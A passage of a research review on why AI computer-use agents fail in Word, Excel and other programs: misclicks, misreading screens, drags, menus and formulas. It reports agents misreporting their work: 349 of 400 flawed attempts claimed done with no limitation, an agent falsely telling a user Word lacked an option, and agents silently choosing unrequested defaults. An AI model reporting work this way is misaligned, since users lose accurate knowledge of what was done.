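A comparison of studies from different years suggests that the most common kinds of error have changed. In 2024, Xie and colleagues named imprecise clicks as a main cause of failure on OSWorld. In April 2025, *Agent S2* (2025) reported that planning failures had become the most frequent type for its own agent on a subset of OSWorld, with grounding errors (failures to locate the right item on the screen) relatively less common. In December 2026, five of the models that Artificial Analysis tested lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. They lost points mostly by misreading the screen. Across all the models tested, 400 finished attempts contained errors, and the agents reported 349 of them as done without mentioning any limitation.

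Each step in this sequence has a problem. *Agent S2* combined a general model with separate tools for pointing, including one for finding controls in screenshots and one for addressing spreadsheet cells directly, so its lower rate of grounding errors may reflect those tools more than any progress in the general model. The result from Artificial Analysis comes from different tasks in a different office suite. For the leading models, it also depends heavily on the two tasks that involve following a drawn line, and trouble with those has little bearing on whether a model misreads cells.

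*NaturalGAIA* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks, suggests the opposite. Operational errors were the largest category for every agent design, at 19% to 30%, even with advanced models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, this category includes both pointing errors, such as wrong coordinates on crowded screens, and actions that came too late because a pop-up had appeared while the model was still working out what to do.

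Kodandaram's data provides the closest thing to a direct test of whether better models make relatively fewer pointing errors, because five models attempted the same commands and the same annotators labelled the results. If better models did, GPT-5 should have a smaller share of ungrounded actions than the other four models, but its share is 24.6% and theirs is 22.2% combined. As a proportion of all commands, ungrounded actions are 11.7% for GPT-5 and 12.8% for the others, which is almost no improvement. Termination errors don't show the expected shift either. They make up 17.6% of GPT-5's partial completions and 19.5% of the others'.

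The clear differences between GPT-5 and the other models are in learned procedures and defaults. GPT-5 followed familiar but unsuitable steps in 8.1% of all commands, against 4.6% for the other models, and chose a common option instead of the requested one in 5.4%, against 3.2%. A model that knows more about Word may be more likely to rely on that knowledge than on the menu it is shown. But GPT-5's failures also have more labels each, an average of about 1.26 against 1.01, so the labelling may account for part of both differences. GPT-5 was also the only model that ran live on the participants' own computers.

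This test is weak evidence against a shift for two reasons. All five models had the accessibility tree, so they relied less on accurate aim than an agent with only a screenshot would. The best and worst models are also only 15 percentage points apart, and none is nearly as capable as the models of December 2026.

The shares can also change without any kind of error becoming more common. Suppose an older model loses 60 points out of 100, including 30 to pointing errors and 10 to reading errors, and a newer model loses only 2, both to reading errors. The share of points lost to reading errors rises from 17% to 100%, even though the number falls from 10 to 2.

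Better recovery could produce the same pattern, because failure counts leave out errors that the agent corrected in time. If an agent gets better at noticing missed clicks, for example, fewer pointing errors will appear in the counts even if its aim stays the same. Bu and colleagues restarted agents shortly after a mistake and measured how often they still completed the task. The agents recovered from low-level execution errors much more often than from planning errors or misjudgments of their own progress.

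There is good evidence that the strongest models now rarely fail short office tasks because of a bad click. The evidence that reading and checking errors replace pointing errors is much weaker, since most of the error classification schemes did not include reading errors and the studies that measured them used different tasks. To settle the question, researchers would need to test an old and a new model on the same tasks, using only screenshots, and have the same annotators label the errors of both.

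## Why do agents misread the screen or click in the wrong place?

Both errors are failures of grounding, which covers both reading the screen and acting on it. To read a sheet, the agent has to recognise that a few dark pixels are the number 52 and that they sit in the June column. To act on the sheet, it has to turn "select C5" into a pair of screen coordinates. In 2024, Xie and colleagues saw GPT-4V plan the right steps in detail and then click in the wrong place. Claude 3 misread the sheet, treating column B in Calc as column C.

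Agents have to read visual cues as well as text and numbers. For example, Word shades the Bold button slightly when the selected text is bold. If an agent misses the shading and clicks the button to make a heading bold, it removes the bold that was already there, even though it clicked in the right place.

### How does a model produce coordinates?

Most models write coordinates as text, the same way they write words, so one wrong digit can put a click far from its target. For example, writing (210, 337) instead of (210, 237) puts the click 100 pixels too low, which is five rows in a sheet with 20-pixel rows.

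Models also write coordinates in different formats. For *DragOn*, a benchmark of drag actions, Bout, Langevin and Riochet (2026) queried each model in its recommended format. The table shows how these models would write the centre of a 1920 by 1080 screen.

| Models | Format | Centre of the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 | Pixels | (960, 540) |
| Kimi K2.5 | Fractions from 0 to 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
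| Qwen3.5, Holo3 | Grid from 0 to 1000 | (500, 500) |

The program around the model has to convert the model's coordinates correctly. If it treats (500, 500) as pixels when they stand for the centre of the screen, the click lands 460 pixels too far left and 40 pixels too high. In a sheet with cells of 64 by 20 pixels, the click is off by about seven columns and two rows. Someone reading the trajectory would probably blame the model, although its coordinates were correct.

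Some systems don't require the model to write coordinates. *GUI-Actor* (2025) has the model pick out the relevant part of the image. *Seg2Click* (2026) has it mark all the pixels where a click would work, and ordinary code then chooses a point among them. With the same small base model, *Seg2Click* hit 47.0% of the targets in a hard test on professional software, compared with 42.2% for *GUI-Actor*.

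Another option is to divide the work between two models: a planner that decides what to do and describes it in words, and a grounding model that finds the place on the screen. Liao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Clicking* on three OSWorld tasks that required selecting text by dragging. OpenAI's o3 completed none of them alone and all three with a grounding model trained on drags. Three tasks are very few, but the result is consistent with o3 planning the right action and failing to locate where to perform it. This design can still fail when the planner's description is ambiguous, such as "Click the total" on a sheet with two totals.

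### What does shrinking a screenshot do to a cell?

A common default size for an Excel cell is 64 by 20 pixels. If the agent's program reduces a 1920 by 1080 screenshot to 1280 by 720, the cell shrinks to about 43 by 13 pixels. Its centre is 6.7 pixels from its top and bottom edges, so a click that misses the centre vertically by 7 pixels, about 1% of the screenshot's height, selects the wrong row. The horizontal margin is 21 pixels, so an agent whose errors are equally large in both directions will hit the wrong row much more often than the wrong column.

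Setting the sheet's zoom to 200% doubles the margin:

| | 100% zoom | 200% zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Cell on the screen | 64 × 20 pixels | 128 × 40 pixels |
| Cell in the reduced screenshot | 43 × 13 pixels | 85 × 27 pixels |
| Smallest vertical miss that selects another row | 7 pixels | 14 pixels |
| Share of the screen's area | 0.06% | 0.25% |

The drawback is that only about a quarter as many cells fit on the screen. The agent has to scroll more, and once the header row is out of sight, it can easily mistake the May column for the June column. The agent may therefore make fewer pointing errors but more reading errors.

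Shrinking also makes digits harder to read. A digit that is 10 pixels tall on the screen is about 7 pixels tall in the reduced screenshot. A 3 and an 8 differ only in short strokes on the left, one or two pixels wide, and shrinking blends those strokes with the white around them. Enlarging the reduced screenshot does not bring them back, so the program has to crop the region from the full-size original.

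Xie and colleagues tested how screenshot resolution affects agents on a tenth of OSWorld's tasks. With plain screenshots, agents did worse as the image got smaller. However, their coordinates still had to fit the full 1920 by 1080 screen, so the mismatch may have hurt them as well as the lost detail. When agents could name a numbered box instead of giving coordinates, shrinking the image to 768 by 432 improved their results, and only shrinking it further made them worse. With so few tasks, this could be partly chance, but it suggests that agents needed the extra pixels more for aiming than for understanding the screen.

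### How well do models hit small targets in Office?

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is now a common test of how accurately models locate controls on a screen. Experienced users of professional software took screenshots during their normal work, marked one control in each and wrote an instruction for it. The model gets the screenshot and the instruction, and has to pick a point inside the marked area. On average, the target fills 0.07% of the screenshot, about the same as the spreadsheet cell at 100% zoom. In ScreenSpot, an earlier test, the average was 2.01%.

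Of the 1,581 targets, 230 are in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Of these, 177 have a text label and 53 are icons with no text. *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026) reports these hit rates for the office targets, in percent:

| Model | Text | Icons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| GUI-Actor-7B | 69.5 | 41.5 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 77.4 | 39.6 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 81.4 | 39.6 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 88.7 | 62.3 |

Icons are harder than text because the model has to know what each picture stands for. If the instruction is to copy a paragraph's formatting, no text on the screen connects that request to the small paintbrush icon. The larger version of GUI-Owl did slightly better than the smaller one on text but no better on icons.

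Agents also make these errors because they don't get enough visual detail from the screen. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) describes a method that makes a model look more closely at selected regions before it answers. Qwen3-VL found 19 of the 53 office icons (35.8%) without the method and 36 (67.9%) with it. The model could probably already interpret many of the icons it had missed, but lacked enough visual detail to identify them.

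Li and colleagues had already found that narrowing the search helps a lot. Their best method had GPT-4o suggest where the control was likely to be, then cropped the screenshot to that region and repeated the search inside it. This raised the score of OS-Atlas-7B, a grounding model, from 18.9% to 48.1% on the whole test. A much simpler method, which crops to the area around the model's first guess and asks again, reached 40.2%. But it fails when the first guess is so far off that the target lies outside the cropped area.

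Scores on the whole test have risen quickly since then. Gemini 3 Pro reached 72.7% in late 2025. In October 2026, *MHVF* (2026) listed 87.9% for GPT-5.5 with a method that crops the image in stages.

Results from different teams are hard to compare. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) reports that training on artificially generated screens raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 31.7% to 57.1%, with the largest gains in the office programs. Yet *BiGrounder* (2026) reports 64.5% for the same model before any extra training. The two teams presumably used different image sizes or prompts, and that difference seems to have affected the score more than the training did.

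The test is also harder than real work in some ways. The people who took the screenshots turned off display scaling, so the controls are smaller than they would be on many users' screens. The model also gets only a still picture, while a working agent can hover over an unfamiliar icon to see its name, or notice that it has opened the wrong menu and close it.

### Why are drags harder than clicks?

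To drag something, an agent has to get both the start point and the end point right. If it hits each point 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets both right 81% of the time. At 70% per point, that falls to 49%. The end point may also have nothing visible to aim at. To make a picture 30% wider, for example, the agent has to work out where the edge should end up and release the mouse there.

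Bout and colleagues count 50 OSWorld tasks that require at least one drag. Of these, 18 are in Calc, 9 in Writer and 7 in Impress, so more than a third of all Calc and Writer tasks require dragging. For their own test, they generated documents, spreadsheets, slides and web pages so that they could calculate the correct start and end points of each drag exactly. The model gets one screenshot and has to give both points. The table shows the success rates in percent from June 2026, with 250 examples per column.

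| Model | Selecting text | Spreadsheet cells | Resizing and rotating | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.6 | 37.2 | 8.8 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 45.6 |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | 20.8 | 34.4 | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| The same Qwen model, trained on drags | 33.2 | 13.2 | 32.0 | 62.8 |

Training in computer use helps agents avoid these errors. Holo3 has the same architecture and size as Qwen3.5 but has had extra training of this kind. On an OSWorld task that involves filling a formula down a column, Holo3 selected the right range of cells and completed the task, while Qwen3.5 selected the wrong range and failed.

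Text is difficult to select because the correct boundary is a narrow gap between two characters. Liao and colleagues tested this with 5,333 selections in Word, PowerPoint and PDF readers. They counted a selection as correct if it began and ended at the right words and both points were within 3 pixels of the correct position. They made an exception for snapping, which stops a selection at the last character when someone drags past the end of a line. If a sentence ends in the middle of a line, dragging too far can select part of the next sentence.

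When dragging to select text, OpenAI's computer-use agent succeeded 16.0% of the time and Claude's succeeded 18.1% of the time. OpenAI's agent did much better when the passage stood apart from other text (21.4%) than in dense text (8.1%). The end points of both agents' selections were about ten words off on average. A few huge misses may inflate that average, but an error of ten words is too large to blame on imprecise cursor placement. The agents often seem to have picked out the wrong passage, so their failures are partly reading errors.

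Agents also click when they should drag. Claude's agent attempted a drag in only 47.4% of cases. A hint in its instructions raised this to 96.9%, but the success rate of its drags stayed about the same, at 16.6%.

An agent can resize a selected shape by dragging one of the eight small handles on its corners and edges. Another handle rotates the shape. A corner handle changes both width and height, while a side handle changes only one of them. If the agent grabs the border between two handles, it moves the shape instead of resizing it. PowerPoint may also snap the shape to a nearby guide, so the shape can end up a few pixels from where the agent released it.

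Bout and colleagues suggest that most of the remaining resizing errors are small offsets. That fits their own trained model, whose score rises from 32.0% to 57.2% when end points within 15% of the slide's dimensions are accepted. It fits the other models less well. With the same tolerance, GPT-5.4 still fails 73.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 fails 84.0%. The strict score is a little unfair, because it accepts only one end point even where others would give the same result. For example, when a side handle changes only the width, the pointer's vertical position makes no difference.

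An agent with a low drag score can still complete a task, because it can often avoid dragging. OpenAI's and Claude's agents each completed two of the three OSWorld tasks that Liao and colleagues chose, often by clicking three or four times in quick succession to select a whole sentence or paragraph. Keyboard shortcuts can fail too. In *MacAgentBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 tried to replace a table's title in Numbers, Apple's spreadsheet program. The "select all" shortcut didn't select the whole title, and the title became "Tabatable 111le 1".

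Models are also worse at recognising a drag than a click after it has happened. Pillai and colleagues showed eight models screenshots from just before and after an action and asked what the action was. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.96 for clicks and 0.75 for drags. An agent that can't tell what its last drag did will have trouble correcting it.

### How often do bad clicks spoil whole tasks?

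In 2024, Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed attempts by their GPT-4V agents and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75%. One miss often led to others. The agent kept missing until it ran out of steps, or it opened an unrelated window and couldn't get back.

By July 2026, Dong and colleagues had found that planning and checking failures were more common than execution errors, which include bad clicks. But good models still misclicked that year. In *MacAgentBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 double-clicked the wrong spot in the template chooser of Keynote, Apple's presentation program, and created a presentation in "Basic White" instead of "Basic Black".

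*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) has the most detailed figures by type of action. The benchmark has 305 long tasks on Linux computers, divided into 2,814 subgoals that the agent must reach in order. People labelled each step in recorded attempts with the subgoal it was aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step made progress or completed it. The researchers tested AI judges against these labels, then had the best one, GPT-5.6 Sol, label the attempts of 14 models. The table shows the percentage of steps of each type that made progress, and how many tasks each model completed.

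| Model | Click | Drag or move | Keyboard | Scroll | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5 | 74.3 | 92.6 | 93.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3 | 41.0 | 89.2 | 84.1 | 76.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0 | 73.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9 | 66.5 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 41.9 | 38.7 | 54.8 | 48.1 | 39.3 |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0 | 24.2 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 28.9 |

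MiniMax M3 clearly has trouble pointing. Its keyboard steps usually make progress, but its clicks usually don't. In one attempt, it tried to close a window and kept missing the X. Kimi K3 does poorly on every type of action, so bad aim probably doesn't explain all of its errors.

Of the two older Claude models, Opus 4.8 is far better than Opus 4.7 at dragging and somewhat better at clicking, but surprisingly it completed only one percentage point more tasks. It did so in fewer steps, averaging 67 per task compared with 99 for Opus 4.7. A strong model apparently recovers from most of its bad drags, so they add time and expense more often than they ruin the result.

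These figures are an upper limit on pointing errors, because a well-aimed click on the wrong menu doesn't make progress either. The AI judge is also much less reliable on progress than on most other questions. It scored 74.7 out of 100 for agreement with the human labels on progress, while a second person scored 94.1. Gaps of a few points between models therefore mean little, but the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and MiniMax M3 is far too large to be explained by the judge's errors. The tasks cover 31 applications, many of them outside office work.

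### What do reading errors do to the finished file?

When strong models do short office tasks, reading is now a bigger problem than clicking. In the December 2026 audit by Artificial Analysis, reading errors caused between 48% and 100% of each model's lost points, while five leading models lost none to clicking, typing or saving.

Artificial Analysis also ran the same tasks with code tools instead of the browser, and the top models scored 2 to 3 points higher. They had scored 97% or 98% in the browser, so they regained nearly all the points they had lost. Code can take a number directly from the file instead of recognising it in a picture, so this result fits the finding that reading was the main obstacle. It isn't proof, because code also makes other parts of the job easier.

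The damage from a misread digit depends on whether the agent relies on its own reading of the number when it types. In the Supplies.xlsx example, an agent that reads 52 as 62, adds the numbers itself and types the total will enter 210 instead of 200. If it enters =SUM(C2:C4), the misreading does no harm, because Excel adds the values in the cells. A formula can't help when the agent copies a figure from a chart, a scanned page or another program, because the misread number is the only one that reaches the file.

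The position of the misread digit also matters. Reading 3,130 as 3,180 makes the figure 1.6% too high, which few people would notice. Reading it as 8,130 adds 5,000, which someone may catch. Excel accepts both without a warning. The error can also spread if the agent enters the wrong number in a cell that other formulas use. If it misreads a unit price of 4.85 as 4.35, the revenue from 1,200 units comes out 600 too low, and so does every total that includes it. The source of the error is harder to find because the formulas are all correct.

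A misread label can do even more damage, because an agent that mistakes the May column for the June column may get the whole column wrong even if it copies every figure accurately.

Errors in following a drawn line, which account for most of the points the leading models lose, are also hard to spot. Suppose lines connect six names to six messages, and two of the lines cross. An agent that switches lines at the crossing gives each of those two people the other's message. The finished cards look fine because every message is present and spelled correctly. In a line chart, an agent that makes the same mistake puts every value after the crossing in the wrong series. The values still look plausible because they come from the same chart. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the file with the original chart, and an agent doing this has to follow the same lines again.

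## Why do agents look for commands in the wrong menu?

Most Office commands are out of sight at any given time, so an agent has to know or work out which tab, menu or dialog to open. If it opens the wrong one, it can fail even when it reads every label correctly and clicks exactly where it means to.

### How Office arranges its commands

Most commands in Word, Excel and PowerPoint are on the ribbon, a band across the top of the window. The ribbon has tabs such as Home, Insert and Review, and each tab sorts its commands into labelled groups. Some buttons act at once, while others open a menu or a gallery, which shows the options as small pictures. A small arrow at the bottom of some groups opens a dialog with less common settings. A right-click opens a context menu of commands for whatever is under the pointer.

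Microsoft's old design guide, *Windows 7 Ribbons*, recommends that the most common commands take one click and all others on the same tab at most four. These counts assume that the window is maximized and the right tab is already open. But Wang and colleagues mapped the controls of all three programs and found some paths more than ten levels deep.

The path to a command can also change from one computer to another. Dartmouth's *Lock Microsoft Office files with a password* gives two sets of steps for encrypting a Word document. On Windows, the user opens File, then Info, then Protect Document. On a Mac, Protect Document is on the Review tab. Microsoft says Word for the web can't encrypt a document with a password. Even an agent that has learned the steps for one version perfectly will go wrong if it uses them in another.

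Some tabs appear only when the user selects a certain kind of object. PowerPoint shows the Picture Format tab only while an image is selected, so an agent that clicks on an empty part of the slide makes the tab disappear. Several of these tabs can appear at once, for example when someone selects a picture inside a table.

Excel also shows fewer commands in a narrower window, according to the Office reference site Better Solutions. A whole group of commands can shrink to a single button that the agent has to open first. Agents often work on small virtual screens, so they may need an extra click that instructions written for a large monitor leave out.

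Menu names and keyboard shortcuts also depend on the language. Ctrl+N opens a new document in the English version of Word but makes text bold in the Spanish version. Kodandaram and colleagues ran their study only in English and warn that agents may behave differently in other languages.

Labels can change while the agent is working. In Word's Find and Replace dialog, typing "+1" into a text field renames the "Next" button "Go To". Wang and colleagues' mapping software could miss such changes because it learned the paths by clicking on controls and recording what appeared.

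### Invented locations, hidden options and remembered procedures

Kodandaram and colleagues describe several ways agents miss a command. Their agents could read the names of controls as text from the accessibility tree, so errors in visual perception explain few of these failures.

Sometimes the agent invents a location. When a participant asked for password protection, the agent looked for Protect Document on the Home tab, which didn't have that command. The researchers say the correct tab is Review, while Dartmouth's guide puts password encryption under File on Windows, which the participants used, but Home is wrong in both cases. In another case, the agent named the Layout tab correctly but gave it a different control type from the one in the tree, so its action didn't match anything on the screen.

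In other cases, the agent opens the right menu but stops before it reaches the command it needs. Word's Insert Table button opens a grid where the user selects the table's size. The grid goes up to 10 columns and 8 rows, and anything larger requires the "Insert Table" command below it, which opens a dialog. When asked for a 15 by 15 table, agents stopped at the edge of the grid. An agent that can insert a 4 by 4 table may therefore fail when the same request specifies a larger one.

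Agents have the same trouble with margins. The Margins menu offers presets such as Normal and Narrow, and agents could select Narrow when asked. But custom margins require a dialog whose fields appear on the screen and in the tree only after someone opens it. One agent never opened the dialog and told the user that Word had no matching option.

Agents given the same request sometimes chose Normal or Narrow instead. An agent can choose a default like this even when the right option is visible. When a participant asked for a 3D pie chart, the menu showed both 2D and 3D charts, but the agent chose the first pie chart listed. Such a choice may be worse for the user than a false report that the option doesn't exist, because it leaves the document with a plausible setting that nobody asked for.

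The agent may also follow a procedure it remembers, even when the screen shows something different. When asked to insert a comment in Word, the agent went to the Review tab, as described in Microsoft's documentation, but in the version on the screen the command was under Home. This mistake is more understandable than the search for Protect Document, since many versions of Word have a comment button under Review. Agents also tried Word's procedures in OneNote, where some of those procedures don't work.

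GPT-5 made this type of error more often than the other models. It also completed fewer OneNote commands than Claude Sonnet 4.6, 34 of 96 compared with 40. Relying on Word's procedures could explain the difference, but a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

These failures can all leave the requested setting unchanged, but the agent's knowledge differs in each case. An agent that looks for Protect Document under Home doesn't know where the command is in Word. An agent that reaches the edge of the table grid may know that larger tables are possible and still not look for the dialog that creates them. An agent that looks for the comment button under Review knows a real procedure, but not one that matches the program it is using. If missing or outdated knowledge is the main problem, giving the agent the correct menu path should prevent many of these failures.

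### Does it help to tell the agent the path?

Zhou and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4 on 176 tasks from their screen-only benchmark that depend mainly on following the right steps in the interface. They rewrote the instructions to include menu paths, dialog confirmations, the order of the steps and the exact names of objects. For example, one task asks for three named tracks in the audio editor Audacity. The detailed version adds the menu path (Tracks, Add New, Mono Track), the steps for renaming a track and the shortcut for saving, Ctrl+S. They kept the model, the starting files and the grader the same.

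| | Original instructions | With the steps spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| Average share of checks passed | 74.0% | 75.8% |
| Average time per task | 397.0 seconds | 314.8 seconds |

The pass rate rose by half a percentage point, or one task out of 176, while the time per task fell by 20.7%, or 82 seconds. Not knowing where to find commands apparently slowed GPT-5.4 down more than it caused failures, since the model usually found them in the end or failed for some other reason.

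The result is surprising because Zhou and colleagues had classified 38.7% of GPT-5.4's failures as navigation failures. If the same share of the 71 tasks it failed here were navigation failures, and the detailed instructions had fixed all of them, the pass rate would have risen to about 75%. Many navigation failures must therefore have causes that detailed instructions don't remove. An agent that knows it needs the third item in a menu can still click the fourth, or lose track of which dialog is open.

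The experiment's totals could hide larger effects if the detailed instructions helped with some tasks and confused the agent on others. Most of the benchmark's applications are also unrelated to office work. And when an agent has a strict step limit, spending fewer steps on searching can help it succeed by leaving more for the work.

Wang and colleagues found something similar with GPT-5 in the real Word, Excel and PowerPoint. They gave the model a text map of each program's controls and how to reach them. It completed 42.0% of its attempts with the map and 44.4% without it, a difference of two attempts out of 81. Without the map, 14 of its 45 failures came from trouble finding or reaching controls, and the researchers saw similar errors when it had the map.

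The smaller GPT-5-mini did benefit, going from 17.3% to 23.5%. This is only five more successes in 81 attempts, so it is weak evidence, but it is plausible. A smaller model has probably learned less about Office, so a map gives it more new information.

However, even correct instructions may be hard for a weak model to use. *UI-Evol* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of instructions that a GPT-4o agent had found on the web. People judged 90% of them correct, but the agent carried them out successfully only 41% of the time. Some instructions left out steps that a person would take without thinking, some assumed a different starting state, and some recommended actions that the agent was bad at. For example, when the agent needed to select everything, one told it to select text by dragging, though a keyboard shortcut does this in one step.

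Zhang and colleagues then had a model rewrite the instructions after a first attempt at each task. The model compared the screenshots before and after every step to work out what the agent had done, and corrected the instructions that had misled the agent. GPT-4o's success rate on the office tasks in OSWorld rose from 14.3% to 18.0%, and to 23.1% with instructions based on attempts by the stronger model o3. So weaker models can gain from better instructions, at least when these are adapted to the task and to what the agent can do.

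Knowledge also seems to matter more in unfamiliar or specialised programs. *OSExpert* (2026) had agents explore applications before attempting the tasks, and success rates rose from near zero to between 20% and 30%. Part of this gain probably has nothing to do with menus, because the agents also learned to make precise movements reliably. In scientific software, *ScienceCUA* (2026) found that Grok-4.6 completed 40.1% of the tasks with written procedures, and 44.7% when it could also look things up in reference material. Strong models also did much worse in Jin and colleagues' newly written programs than in LibreOffice. GPT-5.4 may have gained so little from written paths because it already knew most of the programs in the test fairly well.

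### Can agents look up the path themselves?

A person who can't find a command often searches for instructions. In *DocOS*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do the same. They wrote 817 tasks for 20 applications and matched each one to a page of official documentation. The agent had 15 steps in a web browser to find the right page, then up to 50 to carry out the task.

The main test used six small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues also ran them without documentation, and again with the correct page supplied. The table shows, in percent, how often each model found the right page and how many tasks it completed under each condition.

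| Model | Found the page | Completed without documentation | Completed after its own search | Completed with the correct page supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 2.5 | 16.7 | 17.3 | 18.0 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 2.9 | 10.2 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 1.5 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| GELab-Zero-4B | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Aguvis-7B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

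Qwen3-VL-8B was by far the best at finding documentation, reaching the right page for about 345 tasks. But it was among the worst at using what it found, completing only about two more tasks with search than without documentation. A 32-billion-parameter version did little better, finding the page in 45.7% of tasks and completing 6.2%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that documentation helps and that finding the right information is a major bottleneck, but their figures support the second point only weakly. Even when given the correct page, no model gained as much as two percentage points over having no documentation, so most of the difficulty must lie in carrying out the instructions.

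The searches failed in a few recurring ways. Some agents reached the right website but stayed on a loosely related page. Others followed incomplete third-party tutorials or started the task without searching.

Agents that had instructions often reached the right part of the program but stopped without changing the setting. With instructions, most models completed nearly all one-step tasks but almost none that took more than four steps. Written instructions can supply the next step, but the agent still has to find each control, act on it and keep its place in the list.

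The completion rates may be somewhat too low. In one attempt, an agent created a folder in the programming tool PyCharm and correctly marked it as a place for tests. The researchers still counted this as a failure because the agent had not clearly checked that the folder's icon had changed. *DocOS* is also only indirect evidence about Office, because it has no tasks in Word, Excel or PowerPoint. Two-thirds of its tasks are in PyCharm, IntelliJ IDEA (a similar programming tool) and the 3D program Blender. The models it tested are also far weaker than the leading ones of December 2026.

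One cause it identifies applies directly to Office, though. Some agents followed the instructions without first putting the program into the state the instructions assumed, such as Blender's Edit Mode, so the later steps had no effect. Instructions for cropping a picture in PowerPoint can fail in the same way if they begin with "open the Picture Format tab", because that tab doesn't appear until the agent selects the picture.

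## What goes wrong with spreadsheet formulas?

An agent can open the right menu, click the right cell and still type the wrong formula. Excel flags some mistakes, such as division by zero, but a sum that leaves out one row looks like any other number.

### From the request to the result

One request in Kodandaram and colleagues' study was "In D2, calculate the average of B2 through B10", which requires the agent to enter =AVERAGE(B2:B10) in D2. They found that agents sometimes produced an incomplete or incorrect formula, and that the error arose before execution, when the agent turned the request into something to type. Accurate clicking can't fix such an error. For example, if the agent chose =AVERAGE(B2,B10), the comma would make Excel average only B2 and B10 instead of all nine cells.

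Next, the agent has to select D2, because Excel puts whatever the agent types into the active cell. The Name box at the top left of the sheet shows that cell's address. Many commands also depend on the active cell. In one task from *Learn from Weaknesses* (2026), a small agent had to freeze the header row and first column so that both stayed visible during scrolling. This requires selecting B2 first, but the Name box showed A1 throughout the attempt. The agent generally clicked cells reliably but had trouble with operations that need a particular selection. An agent that made the same mistake when entering the average would put a correct formula in the wrong cell and overwrite whatever was there.

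The agent can also spoil a formula by not leaving the cell properly. In Point mode, clicking a cell inserts its address into the formula, so an agent that types =B2/ and then clicks D7 to see what is there ends up with =B2/D7. Pressing an arrow key at that point also inserts an address, while Escape discards the formula. If the agent omits the equals sign, Excel stores "SUM(C2:C4)" as text and doesn't calculate it.

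Excel's suggestions can introduce errors as well. When the agent starts typing AVERAGE, the autocomplete list also shows AVERAGEA, which counts text as zero. If eight of the nine cells add up to 800 and the ninth contains "n/a", AVERAGE gives 100 and AVERAGEA gives 88.9. The AutoSum button suggests a range to add based on neighbouring numbers. If the header above the column is the year 2026, stored as a number, AutoSum may include it and turn a total of 400 into 2,426.

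Sometimes the agent doesn't know the function a task requires. *OpenCUA* describes an agent that failed a task for this reason. The task asked for VLOOKUP, which finds a value in a table and returns the matching entry from another column.

A correct range can also become wrong when someone adds data later. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, gives the example of a sheet that adds up the sales of Alice, Bob and Charlie in rows 5 to 7. Someone then adds Diana in row 8, with sales of $6,700, and the total doesn't change. If the formula refers to a column of an Excel table instead of three fixed rows, the range grows with the table.

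Formatting can make a correct result look wrong. A cell with no decimal places shows 0.30 as 0, and an agent that relies on the screenshot may change a correct formula. In a cell with the Text format, Excel shows a newly typed formula instead of its result. Excel also interprets some entries as dates, so "3-4" may become a date in March or April.

Finally, Excel has to calculate the result. It normally does this after every edit, but in a workbook set to manual calculation, the old result stays until someone recalculates it. Agents that edit files through code have a related problem. The common Python library openpyxl writes formulas without calculating them, as *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) points out, so the model can't see a wrong result until another program recalculates the file.

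### Filling a formula down

People who need the same calculation in many rows usually write the formula once and copy it down the column. Excel adjusts the cell addresses in each copy, which is normally what the user wants, but one address often has to stay fixed.

Suppose B2 to B4 hold 120, 80 and 200, and B5 holds their total, 400. The user wants each value's share of the total in column C. In C2, the agent enters =B2/B5 and gets 0.30, which is correct. But Excel interprets B5 in this formula as "one column to the left and three rows down", so when the agent copies the formula to C3, the reference becomes B6, which is empty. Writing the reference as $B$5 prevents this by making it absolute, so it still refers to B5 when the formula is copied.

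| Cell | Without dollar signs | Result | With dollar signs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | =B2/B5 | 0.30 | =B2/$B$5 | 0.30 |
| C3 | =B3/B6 | #DIV/0! | =B3/$B$5 | 0.20 |
| C4 | =B4/B7 | #DIV/0! | =B4/$B$5 | 0.50 |

The error messages at least show that something is wrong. If B6 happened to hold last year's total of 500, C3 would show 0.16 instead of 0.20, with no error message. One quick test is to add up the shares, which should come to 1.

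Too many dollar signs can also cause errors. Suppose column C holds a second year of figures, with 150 in C2 and a total of 500 in C5, and the shares go in columns D and E. If the agent copies =B2/$B$5 from D2 to E2, the formula becomes =C2/$B$5, which divides the second year's figure by the first year's total and gives 0.375 instead of 0.30. The right formula is =B2/B$5, which fixes the row but lets the column change.

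The first cell gives the correct answer in all of these cases, so checking only that cell won't catch the error. For schedule and calendar formulas, *Skill Transfer* (2026) includes written instructions for agents to test the first cell, a neighbour to the side and a cell in the next row before filling the rest. In the example above, checking C3 alone would expose the missing dollar signs.

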